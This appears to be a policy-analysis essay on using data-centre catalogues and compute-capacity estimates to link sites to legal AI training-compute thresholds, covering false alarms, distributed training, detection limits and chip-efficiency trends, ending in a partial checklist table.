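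Catalogues are much better suited to this kind of line because they estimate a theoretical maximum, and the analyst doesn't have to know what anyone trained. However, Epoch AI can count neighbouring buildings as one site even if no fast network joins them, while the US order required a single data centre. Precision also matters again, since Huawei's Horinger site would be over a 10^20 line at its 8-bit peak rate but under it at its 16-bit rate. The order also counted integer operations, which would have favoured using the 8-bit rate.

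Some proposals for international treaties also use hardware limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI, four of which specify numbers. Two of those four, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and the other by Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence for clusters above a certain speed and ban those above a higher one. The table converts their limits, and the US reporting line, into H100s at 16-bit precision, with 1,450 W of IT power per chip.

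| Line | FLOP/s | H100s | IT power | Time to 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 10^17 | 100 | 0.15 MW | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre, licence | 10^18 | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 290 days |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10^19 | 10,000 | 15 MW | 29 days |
| Aguirre, ban; US order, reporting | 10^20 | 100,000 | 150 MW | 2.9 days |

Both proposals also limit the total compute for one model, requiring a licence above 10^25 FLOP and banning models above 10^27. Dividing each total by the matching speed limit gives the time a cluster at that limit would need to reach the total at full speed. This is 116 days at both levels in Aguirre's proposal and 3.2 years in Miotti and colleagues'. Miotti and colleagues' limits are much stricter, because no realistic run on a permitted cluster could reach the forbidden total. Under Aguirre's limits, a cluster at 40% utilisation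 would need 290 days, which is long for a training run but not impossible.

A third proposal, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about 50 years to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The limit is low partly because the proposal bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and partly because many small clusters could work together. A power-based catalogue could help enforce a 150 MW limit but would be useless for a 16-chip limit, because 16 H100s need about 23 kW.

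### A first filter or a poor proxy?

The best argument for a line based on training compute is that a developer knows how much compute a model will use before the model exists. Benchmark scores, user numbers and dangerous abilities can't be measured until there is a model to test, and by then the developer may be about to release it. Erben and colleagues consider training compute the best measure available before deployment, and add that cloud companies could potentially check it without seeing a developer's secrets. Models trained with more compute also cost more to train, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to follow them. Errors in a first filter are tolerable if someone can correct them later, and the Act allows this by letting developers contest the classification of a model above the line and letting the Commission designate models below it.

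The best argument against the threshold is that developers increasingly improve models in ways that the training total doesn't capture. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem by computing for longer when it answers, which doesn't count as training. Distillation passes a large model's abilities to a smaller one, but the smaller model's total leaves out the large model's training. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation every year. Erben and colleagues, who support the threshold, accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened for reasons like these.

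Epoch AI's benchmark method gives a rough idea of how strong the link between computation and performance still was for ordinary language models. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly small given that the known totals ranged from 7 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so computation clearly predicts performance. But some errors were much larger: the method inferred 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP from DeepSeek-V2's scores, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch AI had also left less efficient models out of the comparison, which would have made the link look tighter, and it didn't use the method for reasoning models because the relationship may be different for them.

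Training compute is a rough measure, but it can still separate the frontier from the thousands of models far below it. It can't rank models that are close together. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, rather than to mark a fixed level of ability. The 10^25 FLOP line was already too low for that in mid-2025, when at least 33 models were probably above it. The case for keeping a compute threshold is therefore much stronger than the case for keeping it at 10^25.

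## When does the estimate flag a site that trains no frontier model?

A few megawatts of H100s could train a model using 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so nearly every site in a catalogue passes the test, including sites that only run finished models. A pass becomes a false alarm when someone takes it as evidence that the site has trained such a model.

### Nearly every site passes

Globaia (2026), which makes scientific visualisations, published a copy of Epoch AI's catalogue in September 2026. The smallest site in it appears to be an xAI cluster in Atlanta, with 17 MW of IT power and 11,470 H100e. The table shows how much training the four smallest sites and four larger ones could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

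| Site | H100e | Total with 16-bit numbers (FLOP) | Total with 8-bit numbers (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI QTS Atlanta | 11,470 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 31,885 | 9.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| CoreWeave Dalton | 32,239 | 9.9 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Microsoft SAT14, San Antonio | 45,174 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
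| Google Omaha | 199,000 | 6.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^27 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 6.8 × 10^27 |

Even the estimate for Atlanta is at least 3.5 times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would help only a little. With 16-bit numbers, the estimates for Atlanta, Zhangbei and Dalton would be below it, the last two by less than 2%. With 8-bit numbers, only Atlanta's would be.

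A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would separate the sites much better. Horinger and the smaller sites fall short of it, while New Carlisle and Colossus 2 easily exceed it. Omaha reaches it only with 8-bit numbers, as would any other site with about 162,000 to 325,000 H100e. But it would also miss some sites that have trained frontier models. Grok 4 took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a site just large enough to train it in 90 days would fall short of the threshold.

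Nearly every site passes partly because catalogues favour large sites. Epoch AI mostly prioritises the sites with the most computing capacity, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. In the older dataset by Pilz and colleagues, a system needed about 2,000 H100e to qualify in March 2025. That is enough for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with 8-bit numbers, so a system that qualified was almost certain to pass.

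How much a pass reveals depends on how much more often it happens at sites that have trained a frontier model than at sites that haven't:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass, if the site trained one) ÷ P(pass, if it didn't)

At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a site is almost certain to pass whether or not it has hosted a frontier training run, so passing barely changes the odds that it has. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the catalogue's 96 sites have hosted one. If all 96 pass, 86 of them are false alarms. If a higher threshold flagged the same ten and only 30 others, a quarter of the flags would be correct.

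### What the chips do instead

The world has far more AI chips than it needs to train models of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those chips could train about 2,200 such models in a year. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries from all developers.

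Many AI chips aren't used by frontier developers. The median estimates for the five developers with the most computing capacity (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e are operating worldwide, or 12 million if chips take two quarters to enter service. That would put the five developers' share at 38% to 51%. Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

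Frontier developers also use most of their own capacity for things other than final training runs. The best recent figures come from company accounts and reports on spending.

| Company and period | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Serving paying customers | At most 27% of compute cost |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Training, research and internal use | At least 66% of compute cost |
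| OpenAI, 2025 | Research and development, including training | About half of compute |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Final training runs | 9.6% of R&D compute spending |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | Final training runs | 22.6% of R&D compute spending |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | Final training runs | 12.3% of R&D compute spending |

The Anthropic figures come from the prospectus for its stock-market listing, as analysed in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in six months. Tom's Hardware subtracted the $2.38 billion cost of serving paying customers and up to $640 million for free users, which left at least $5.93 billion. That remainder includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, so it is not all research.

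Only the last three rows isolate final training runs. For OpenAI, Epoch AI compared reports of the company's total compute expenses with its own estimates of what the released models cost to train, leaving out the trial runs that prepared for them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did the same for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. They matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, and converted training compute into money:

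cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimate is based on an assumed peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip for most models, an MFU of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At the midpoints of those ranges, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $25 million.

These results are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%) if their training is left out. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, and the lower range would at least double the cost of that part of training. Still, all three companies spent most of the money on something other than final runs.

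These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because, as Denain and Wu note, experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. But spending better indicates how much of a site's chip time goes to each kind of work, because developers rent chips by the hour.

If OpenAI's 9.6% still held in 2025, final runs took about 5% of all its compute that year. Applying the lowest and highest shares in the table to Anthropic's 66% gives 6% to 15%. These calculations combine different years and companies, so they give only a rough idea of the likely share.

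However, a small share doesn't rule out a frontier training run at a site. Five per cent of Omaha's capacity over 90 days would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's threshold. A company's average share also doesn't apply to each of its buildings. A large run needs thousands of closely linked chips, so a developer will probably concentrate it at a few sites and use the remaining sites for other work. Anthropic's prospectus gives no breakdown by site and describes the company's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

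More capacity doesn't necessarily lead to bigger training runs either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, even though the company's annual spending on R&D compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Much of the extra capacity can go to small experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes such experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run.

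### Chips that can't all join one run

A single training run may not be able to use all the chips counted in a site's H100e. Pilz and colleagues warn that a system's theoretical performance doesn't necessarily correspond to its usefulness for large-scale training. One reason is that slow network links between chips lower utilisation.

A poor network matters much less at the 10^25 line than at higher lines. With 16-bit numbers, Omaha would need a utilisation of only 0.65% to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The Atlanta cluster would need 11%, which is also below the 18% that Reflection averaged with its Beam model. But if Omaha's three buildings couldn't work together, the most that one of them could do in 90 days with 8-bit numbers is 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP. That is below a line at 10^27, which the site as a whole passes.

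Mixed generations of chips cause a similar problem. Microsoft's San Antonio site has an estimated 12,963 H100s from 2024 and 12,750 B300s from 2026. If a developer gave every chip the same amount of work, the B300s would have to wait for the H100s, and all 25,713 chips would do the work of about 25,700 H100s. The B300s alone are equivalent to 32,200 H100s, so the developer would do better to leave the older chips out. A 90-day run on the B300s with 16-bit numbers would perform 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 line, although the site's total capacity is well above it. A developer could recover some of the difference by giving the H100s less work, but that takes extra engineering.

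Software can also make a chip less useful than its data sheet suggests. Pilz and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis assessment that AMD's MI300X, despite its higher theoretical speed, is less useful for large-scale training than Nvidia's H100.

Some chips are much better suited to serving users than to training. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed, but on some workloads it serves users about as well because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei site has 213,000 H20s. The H100e count allows for their low speed, and the site still passes the 10^25 test by a factor of almost ten. But the count doesn't reflect that Alibaba would have good reason to use these chips for serving.

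A site may also contain ordinary cloud servers, which an analyst could mistake for AI capacity. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than a gigawatt of capacity, with about 500 MW for AI. An analyst who assumed that the whole gigawatt powered AI chips would roughly double the estimated number of chips.

### Owners, tenants and users

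Even if all the chips could work together, it may be unclear who controls them. Different companies can run the building, own the chips and use them. In southern Norway, for example, Bulk Infrastructure developed a 42 MW building for about 20,000 B200s that belong to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. The Globaia copy of the catalogue lists OpenAI as the user, but Epoch AI marks this as speculative. At a site in New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius owns the chips and Microsoft is the likely user. Microsoft also rents computing to others, so one of its customers may be using the chips.

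Epoch AI names a user for 161 of its 248 records of chips, or 65%. Even when it knows the tenant, it may not know how much of the site they use, because rental agreements are often secret. Shared buildings also make power harder to estimate. xAI rents only part of a building in Atlanta, so an analyst who counted the cooling units would include other tenants' equipment. Epoch AI instead used the chip numbers in documents filed with the county's development authority.

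Tenants can also change quickly. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for itself. According to Tom's Hardware, either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027. A typical large training run also lasts about 90 days, so a catalogue entry that was right when a run began could list the wrong developer by the end of the run.

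Public computing centres are designed to serve many users. The European Union is creating 19 "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100e each, according to the think tank interface, to give small companies, researchers and startups access to computing power. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 25,000 H100e could perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a full-sized factory would pass the test. But if eight users shared it equally, none of them could reach 10^25 FLOP in that time. Whether any user could train a frontier model therefore depends more on how the factory allocates computing time than on its hardware, and satellite images can't show that allocation.

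### Training shares that nobody observed

One apparent solution is to multiply each site's capacity by the share that goes to training. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, obtained such shares from a language model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini passages about each site from company reports, policy documents and news articles. They then asked it for the number of chips used for training and for inference, the chips' average power, their utilisation and their operating hours. The study uses the answers to calculate a site's electricity consumption:

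IT energy = training chips × power × utilisation × hours + inference chips × power × utilisation × hours

Neither the study nor GPT-4o-mini measured what the chips were doing. If the passages don't give the split between the chips' uses, the answer is a guess, even with notes and references.

Chen and colleagues checked their total electricity forecast against one from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which expects data centres worldwide to use 945 TWh in 2030. If large cloud sites use 70% of that, and the six companies in the study account for 40% of the cloud sites' use, the companies would use 945 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 265 TWh. This agrees reasonably well with the study's forecasts, which range from 239 to 295 TWh. The check doesn't test the training shares, because different shares can give the same total.

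Take a site with 100,000 chips that draw 1 kW each. If 10,000 of them train models at 90% utilisation and 90,000 serve users at 30%, the site uses an average of 36 MW. If 40,000 train at 60% and 60,000 serve at 20%, it also uses 36 MW. A site's average power is therefore weak evidence of how many of its chips train models. A match with the IEA's total is even weaker evidence, because that total combines many sites.

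Guessed training shares are acceptable in a forecast of regional electricity demand, where errors at individual sites may partly cancel out and the forecaster can try several values, but they are not evidence about any particular site. Even a correct share would cover all training, including small experiments and unreleased models, so it wouldn't show whether any single model had passed 10^25 FLOP.

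### Using the ceiling to rule sites out

A defender of the method could reply that a ceiling is only meant to rule out sites that could not have trained a model above the threshold. False alarms are acceptable for that purpose, because a flag only means that someone should look more closely. Pilz and colleagues similarly include systems with inadequate networks, because an owner could upgrade the network for roughly 10% to 20% of the system's total cost and could then use the system for a large training run.

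The estimate can rule out a site if the site's maximum computation is below the amount needed to train a frontier model. If the Atlanta cluster ran at its full 8-bit rate for a year, it would perform 7.2 × 10^26 operations. As long as the chip count is right and nobody trains at a lower precision, the cluster could not train a 10^27 FLOP model by itself in that time. An inspector looking for such a model could safely check this cluster last.

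The ceiling rules out almost no sites at the compute thresholds now in law. The table shows how small a site must be to fall short of each threshold after running at its full 8-bit rate for 90 days.

| Line | A site is ruled out below | IT power, if it uses H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 650 H100e | 0.9 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 6,500 H100e | 9.4 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 65,000 H100e | 94 MW |

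Even the smallest site in the catalogue is well above the first two limits, so screening with either one would send every site in the catalogue to the next stage and save an inspector no work.

The defence also depends on someone being able to check flagged sites further. A regulator that can demand a developer's records can clear a wrongly flagged site, so the false alarm causes only some delay and paperwork. A journalist or a rival government usually can't obtain those records, so the flag may never be checked. Anyone who counts flagged sites to estimate how many frontier models exist, or treats a flag as grounds for suspicion, is using the ceiling as evidence of training.

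## When does the estimate miss training that crossed the line?

An analyst using a catalogue of data centres can also miss a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. This usually happens because the site isn't in the catalogue, or because the developer used several small sites and the analyst checked them one at a time. An estimate that is too low is seldom the cause, since nearly every site in Epoch AI's hub could reach that total alone.

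### How developers split a run

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide the work among many chips that work in sync. This normally requires fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware that one operator owns (*Agora*, 2026).

The simplest way to split a run between sites is data parallelism. Each site has a copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of training text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of how much to adjust each parameter. The sites exchange their gradients, combine them and make the same adjustment to every copy before starting the next batch. Developers can also divide a single multiplication among several chips, but those chips exchange data so often that they need to be close together.

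*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, but pre-trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several, using data parallelism between buildings. About 11% of the network traffic passed between buildings. The links that carried it had between an eighth and a third of the bandwidth that the machines could have filled. Meta now plans for regions more than 200 km apart, and has tested the effect of distance with spools of up to 500 km of fibre.

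Other developers have disclosed less. *Multicluster training*, a web page that lists such runs, quotes Google as saying it trained the first Gemini model across multiple sites, and notes that OpenAI confirmed multicluster training for GPT-4.5. As of March 2025, it wasn't clear how many sites Google had used or how far apart they were, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart as a test. Nvidia gives a scaling efficiency of 96% for training on thousands of GPUs in separate data centres, so distance need not slow training much.

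Microsoft has built a dedicated fibre network between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 1,000 km apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes a company manager who describes the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job", but Microsoft doesn't name a model it has trained this way. Epoch AI's catalogue lists the two sites separately, although it tags the Wisconsin entry as part of the "Microsoft AI WAN" project. Wisconsin alone could perform 6.9 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at its full 8-bit rate, but a model trained at both sites could use more than that.

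### One run on 23 sites

How far could a developer take this? Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical run using 10 GW of facility power at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with spare capacity. A ring of about 4,800 km of fibre would connect them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs with a combined peak of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 8 bits. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they would perform:

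2 × 10^22 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.30 ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP

That is 100 times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI imagined using all of it to pre-train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Pre-training is the hardest part of training to split across distant sites, because it needs more communication than generating synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

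The test is whether the sites can exchange gradients quickly enough:

1. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run needs about 1.8 million adjustments. To finish in 100 days, the sites have about 4.8 seconds for each.
2. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add at most 5% to that time, or about 250 milliseconds.
3. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so the signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km.
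4. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A link carrying 6 × 10^15 bits a second sends them in about 190 milliseconds.

The exchange therefore takes around 215 milliseconds, which is within the limit. Each link needs 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

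The weakest assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on much smaller runs. DeepSeek used at most 63 million tokens per batch for its V3 model. With batches that small, the sites would have only 0.27 seconds for each adjustment. The same exchange could then make the run almost 80% longer, unless the developer overlapped it with computing or bought faster links. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because a distributed run is harder to manage and has more points of failure.

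Splitting a run this way wouldn't hide it from a test with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because even the smallest of the 23 sites, at 300 MW, would contribute about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, 140 times that limit. It could hide the run if the limit were much higher. If a treaty banned models trained with more than 10^28 FLOP, an inspector who compared each site's contribution with the limit would find every site well below it, even though the whole run used five times the limit.

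### Training over slow links

Links like these would be too expensive for a network of small sites, so researchers have looked for ways to exchange less data. In one method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the accumulated change. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 500. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 32 cuts it by another factor of eight.

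Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as using 1.5 times less compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that training across 10,000 sites would take six times as many FLOP to reach the same performance. So a model trained across many sites could be less capable when it crosses a legal line than one trained in a single building.

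Google has since made the method more robust. It trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). In a simulation of eight data centres, the method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 to 0.84 gigabits a second. In separate experiments with real models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. Google also combined two generations of its chips in one run, so a developer may be able to use older hardware that a conventional run would leave out.

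The largest finished model trained over the internet appears to be Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. 0G, which develops decentralised AI infrastructure, contrasts it with DiLoCoX, a training framework that reached 107 billion parameters in a demonstration that did not produce a model for people to use. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an early, unfinished run of a 100-billion-parameter model on single GPUs around the world, at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. These accounts come from organisations promoting the technology. Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, and Covenant-72B would have needed about 23 trillion of them to reach 10^25 FLOP.

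A catalogue of large data centres would contain none of the computers used in training runs over the internet. As of December 2025, the largest of these runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, or about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional models. Their compute had been growing by a factor of about 20 a year. If that had continued, the largest would have reached the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP around the end of 2026, though there is no public record of one that has. Existing networks may be nearly fast enough. Epoch AI estimated that the biggest active one, Templar, had an effective rate of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which would take 129 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI doubts that such networks will catch up with the frontier this decade, but the EU's line is now far below the frontier.

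### Three sites below the line, one model above it

A developer can spread a model's compute over several sites without splitting pre-training. Microsoft describes training as a range of separate workloads, including pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. Each can run at a different site. During reinforcement learning for the model INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines around the world attempted tasks, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

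Suppose a developer has three sites with 2,500 H100s each, or about 3.6 MW of IT power per site. It wants to train a model with 60 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. One site pre-trains the model at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. The other two generate text at 10% utilisation, because their chips spend much of their time waiting for memory.

| Site | Work | Calculation | Total (FLOP) | Time |
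|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pre-training on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 84 days |
| B | A 300-billion-parameter model writes 3 trillion of those tokens | 2 × 3 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 84 days |
| C | Reinforcement learning on 4 trillion tokens of attempts | 8 × 6 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 90 days |
| All | | | 1.09 × 10^25 | |

At Site C, generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. The total is above the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP because the Commission counts the operations used for generating private synthetic data and for later training, as well as those for pre-training. Without the operations used to generate the attempts, the total would still be above the line, at 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

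An analyst who assumed a 90-day run at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers would calculate 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP for each site and conclude that none could have trained the model. With 8-bit numbers, the result would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the analyst would conclude that each of the three could have. An analyst could also miss the model if a single site did all three jobs in turn, because they would take 258 days in total, longer than the assumed 90.

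This arrangement needs no special network. At 4 bytes per token, the synthetic text comes to 12 terabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 27 hours. The same connection can send the finished 60-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per parameter, in 16 minutes. The developer could also post both on hard drives, so the lack of a fast link between two sites is not evidence that they worked on different models.

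At big sites, the capacity estimate will not miss the model, but each site's logs still can. If the three jobs ran at Fairwater Wisconsin, Abilene and New Carlisle, each site would easily pass the capacity test, but its logs would show less than 10^25 FLOP for this model.

### What the catalogues leave out

A search of a catalogue for possible training sites will miss any site that isn't listed. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in the hub account for 46% of worldwide capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%), using a worldwide total based on its estimates of chip sales. Both capacities are uncertain, and chips that have been bought but not yet installed complicate the comparison, so a wide interval is unsurprising.

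The hub's sites have 15.1 GW of IT power. If the missing capacity uses the same power per H100e, it totals about 18 GW, with an interval of 4 to 35 GW. Even 4 GW could power around 850 H100 clusters of 4.7 MW, each able to train a 10^25 FLOP model in 90 days. Most of the missing chips probably do other work, but there is far more unlisted hardware than training such a model requires.

The hub almost certainly covers a smaller share of sites than of capacity. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, where smaller sites get less attention. Sites below 100 MW may together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing. The hub also generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so it may not include a building where someone trained a model above 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

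Most of the entries are in the United States, probably in part because analysts can't always find permits online for sites elsewhere. They may also have to recognise unfamiliar buildings, such as China's covered substations. The Federation of American Scientists notes that small and medium-sized data centres may be in existing buildings or in cities, without the features that identify a large campus.

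A catalogue may do better for the sites that matter most. The older dataset by Pilz and colleagues had low overall coverage but included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. However, they found many systems by searching a database of notable models, so the dataset was likely to include systems known to have trained those models. The figure doesn't show how well the dataset covers unannounced training.

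### Sites too small to recognise

An analyst could search for the missing sites in satellite images, a method Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable down to about 10 MW. Their figure comes from one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in such images. The classifier found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

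The site of roughly 5 MW that could train a 10^25 FLOP model with H100s is below that limit. But the sample contained no facilities between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it doesn't establish whether the classifier would have found a 5 MW site. Four is also a very small number, and a classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

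However, cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings of that size have cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have them, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW, a data centre can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, it fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

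Electricity records have a similar weakness, because small data centres are hard to distinguish from other customers. A steady load of 10 MW is unusual enough to investigate, but millions of other commercial customers use about as much power as a 0.1 MW data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Concealment makes a site harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They suggest looking for the chips as well as the buildings. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unexplained. If each were as fast as an H100, those chips would be enough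 for about 300 clusters, each able to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

### The site shrinks every year

The 10^25 line stays the same while chips improve, so smaller and smaller sites can reach it. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing speed per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025. Speed per chip grew faster, by a factor of 1.6 a year, because newer chips also use more power.

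A cluster of Nvidia B200s, which were entering service in 2025, needs about 2.5 MW of IT power to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. If efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, the power needed t years after 2025 is:

P = 2.5 MW ÷ 1.34^t

With 8-bit numbers, the site needs half as much power.

| Year the chips enter service | Power needed with 16-bit numbers | Power needed with 8-bit numbers |
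|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5 MW | 1.3 MW |
| 2026 | 1.9 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 2028 | 1.0 MW | 0.5 MW |
| 2030 | 0.6 MW | 0.3 MW |

By 2028, a site of about 1 MW, with cooling equipment like a hospital's, could train a model above the EU's line with 16-bit numbers. On this trend, the power needed wouldn't fall to 0.1 MW until the mid-2030s. Lower precision could bring that forward, but each halving of the number of bits helps only once, and only if the model still trains well. Efficiency may also improve faster or slower than in the table. Epoch AI's projection for Google's Omaha site implies that efficiency will grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, partly because the present average includes older chips. In China, a site that got as little computing speed per megawatt as Huawei's at Horinger would still need about 6.8 MW with 16-bit numbers.

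If satellites still can't detect sites below about 10 MW, better chips will also allow more training to go unnoticed. With B200s and 16-bit numbers, a 10 MW site could perform 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. With chips one year newer and 8-bit numbers, it could perform about 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the lines in California and New York. The site with newer chips would still need about 14 months to match Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

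## What should be checked before a site is linked to a legal threshold?

A capacity estimate can produce both false positives and false negatives, so an analyst needs other evidence to link a site to a legal threshold. The table lists eight questions in the order the analyst should answer them.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the capacity operating? | The owner's figure for capacity in service, or power readings | A finished roof or a planned opening date |
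| 2. Which chips does the site have? | An inventory, or an official filing that names the chips | The types the owner was buying at the time |
| 3. Can the chips work together on one run? | The network design, or a report of a run that used them all | A single catalogue entry for several buildings |
| 4. Who used the chips? | A contract or company statement that covers the right dates | A user whom the catalogue marks as speculative |
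| 5. For how long, and what share of them? | Job logs or billing records | The company's average split between training and other work |
| 6. Which model did they train? | A developer's statement, or checked logs, naming both the model and the site | A training-like rhythm in the site's power use |
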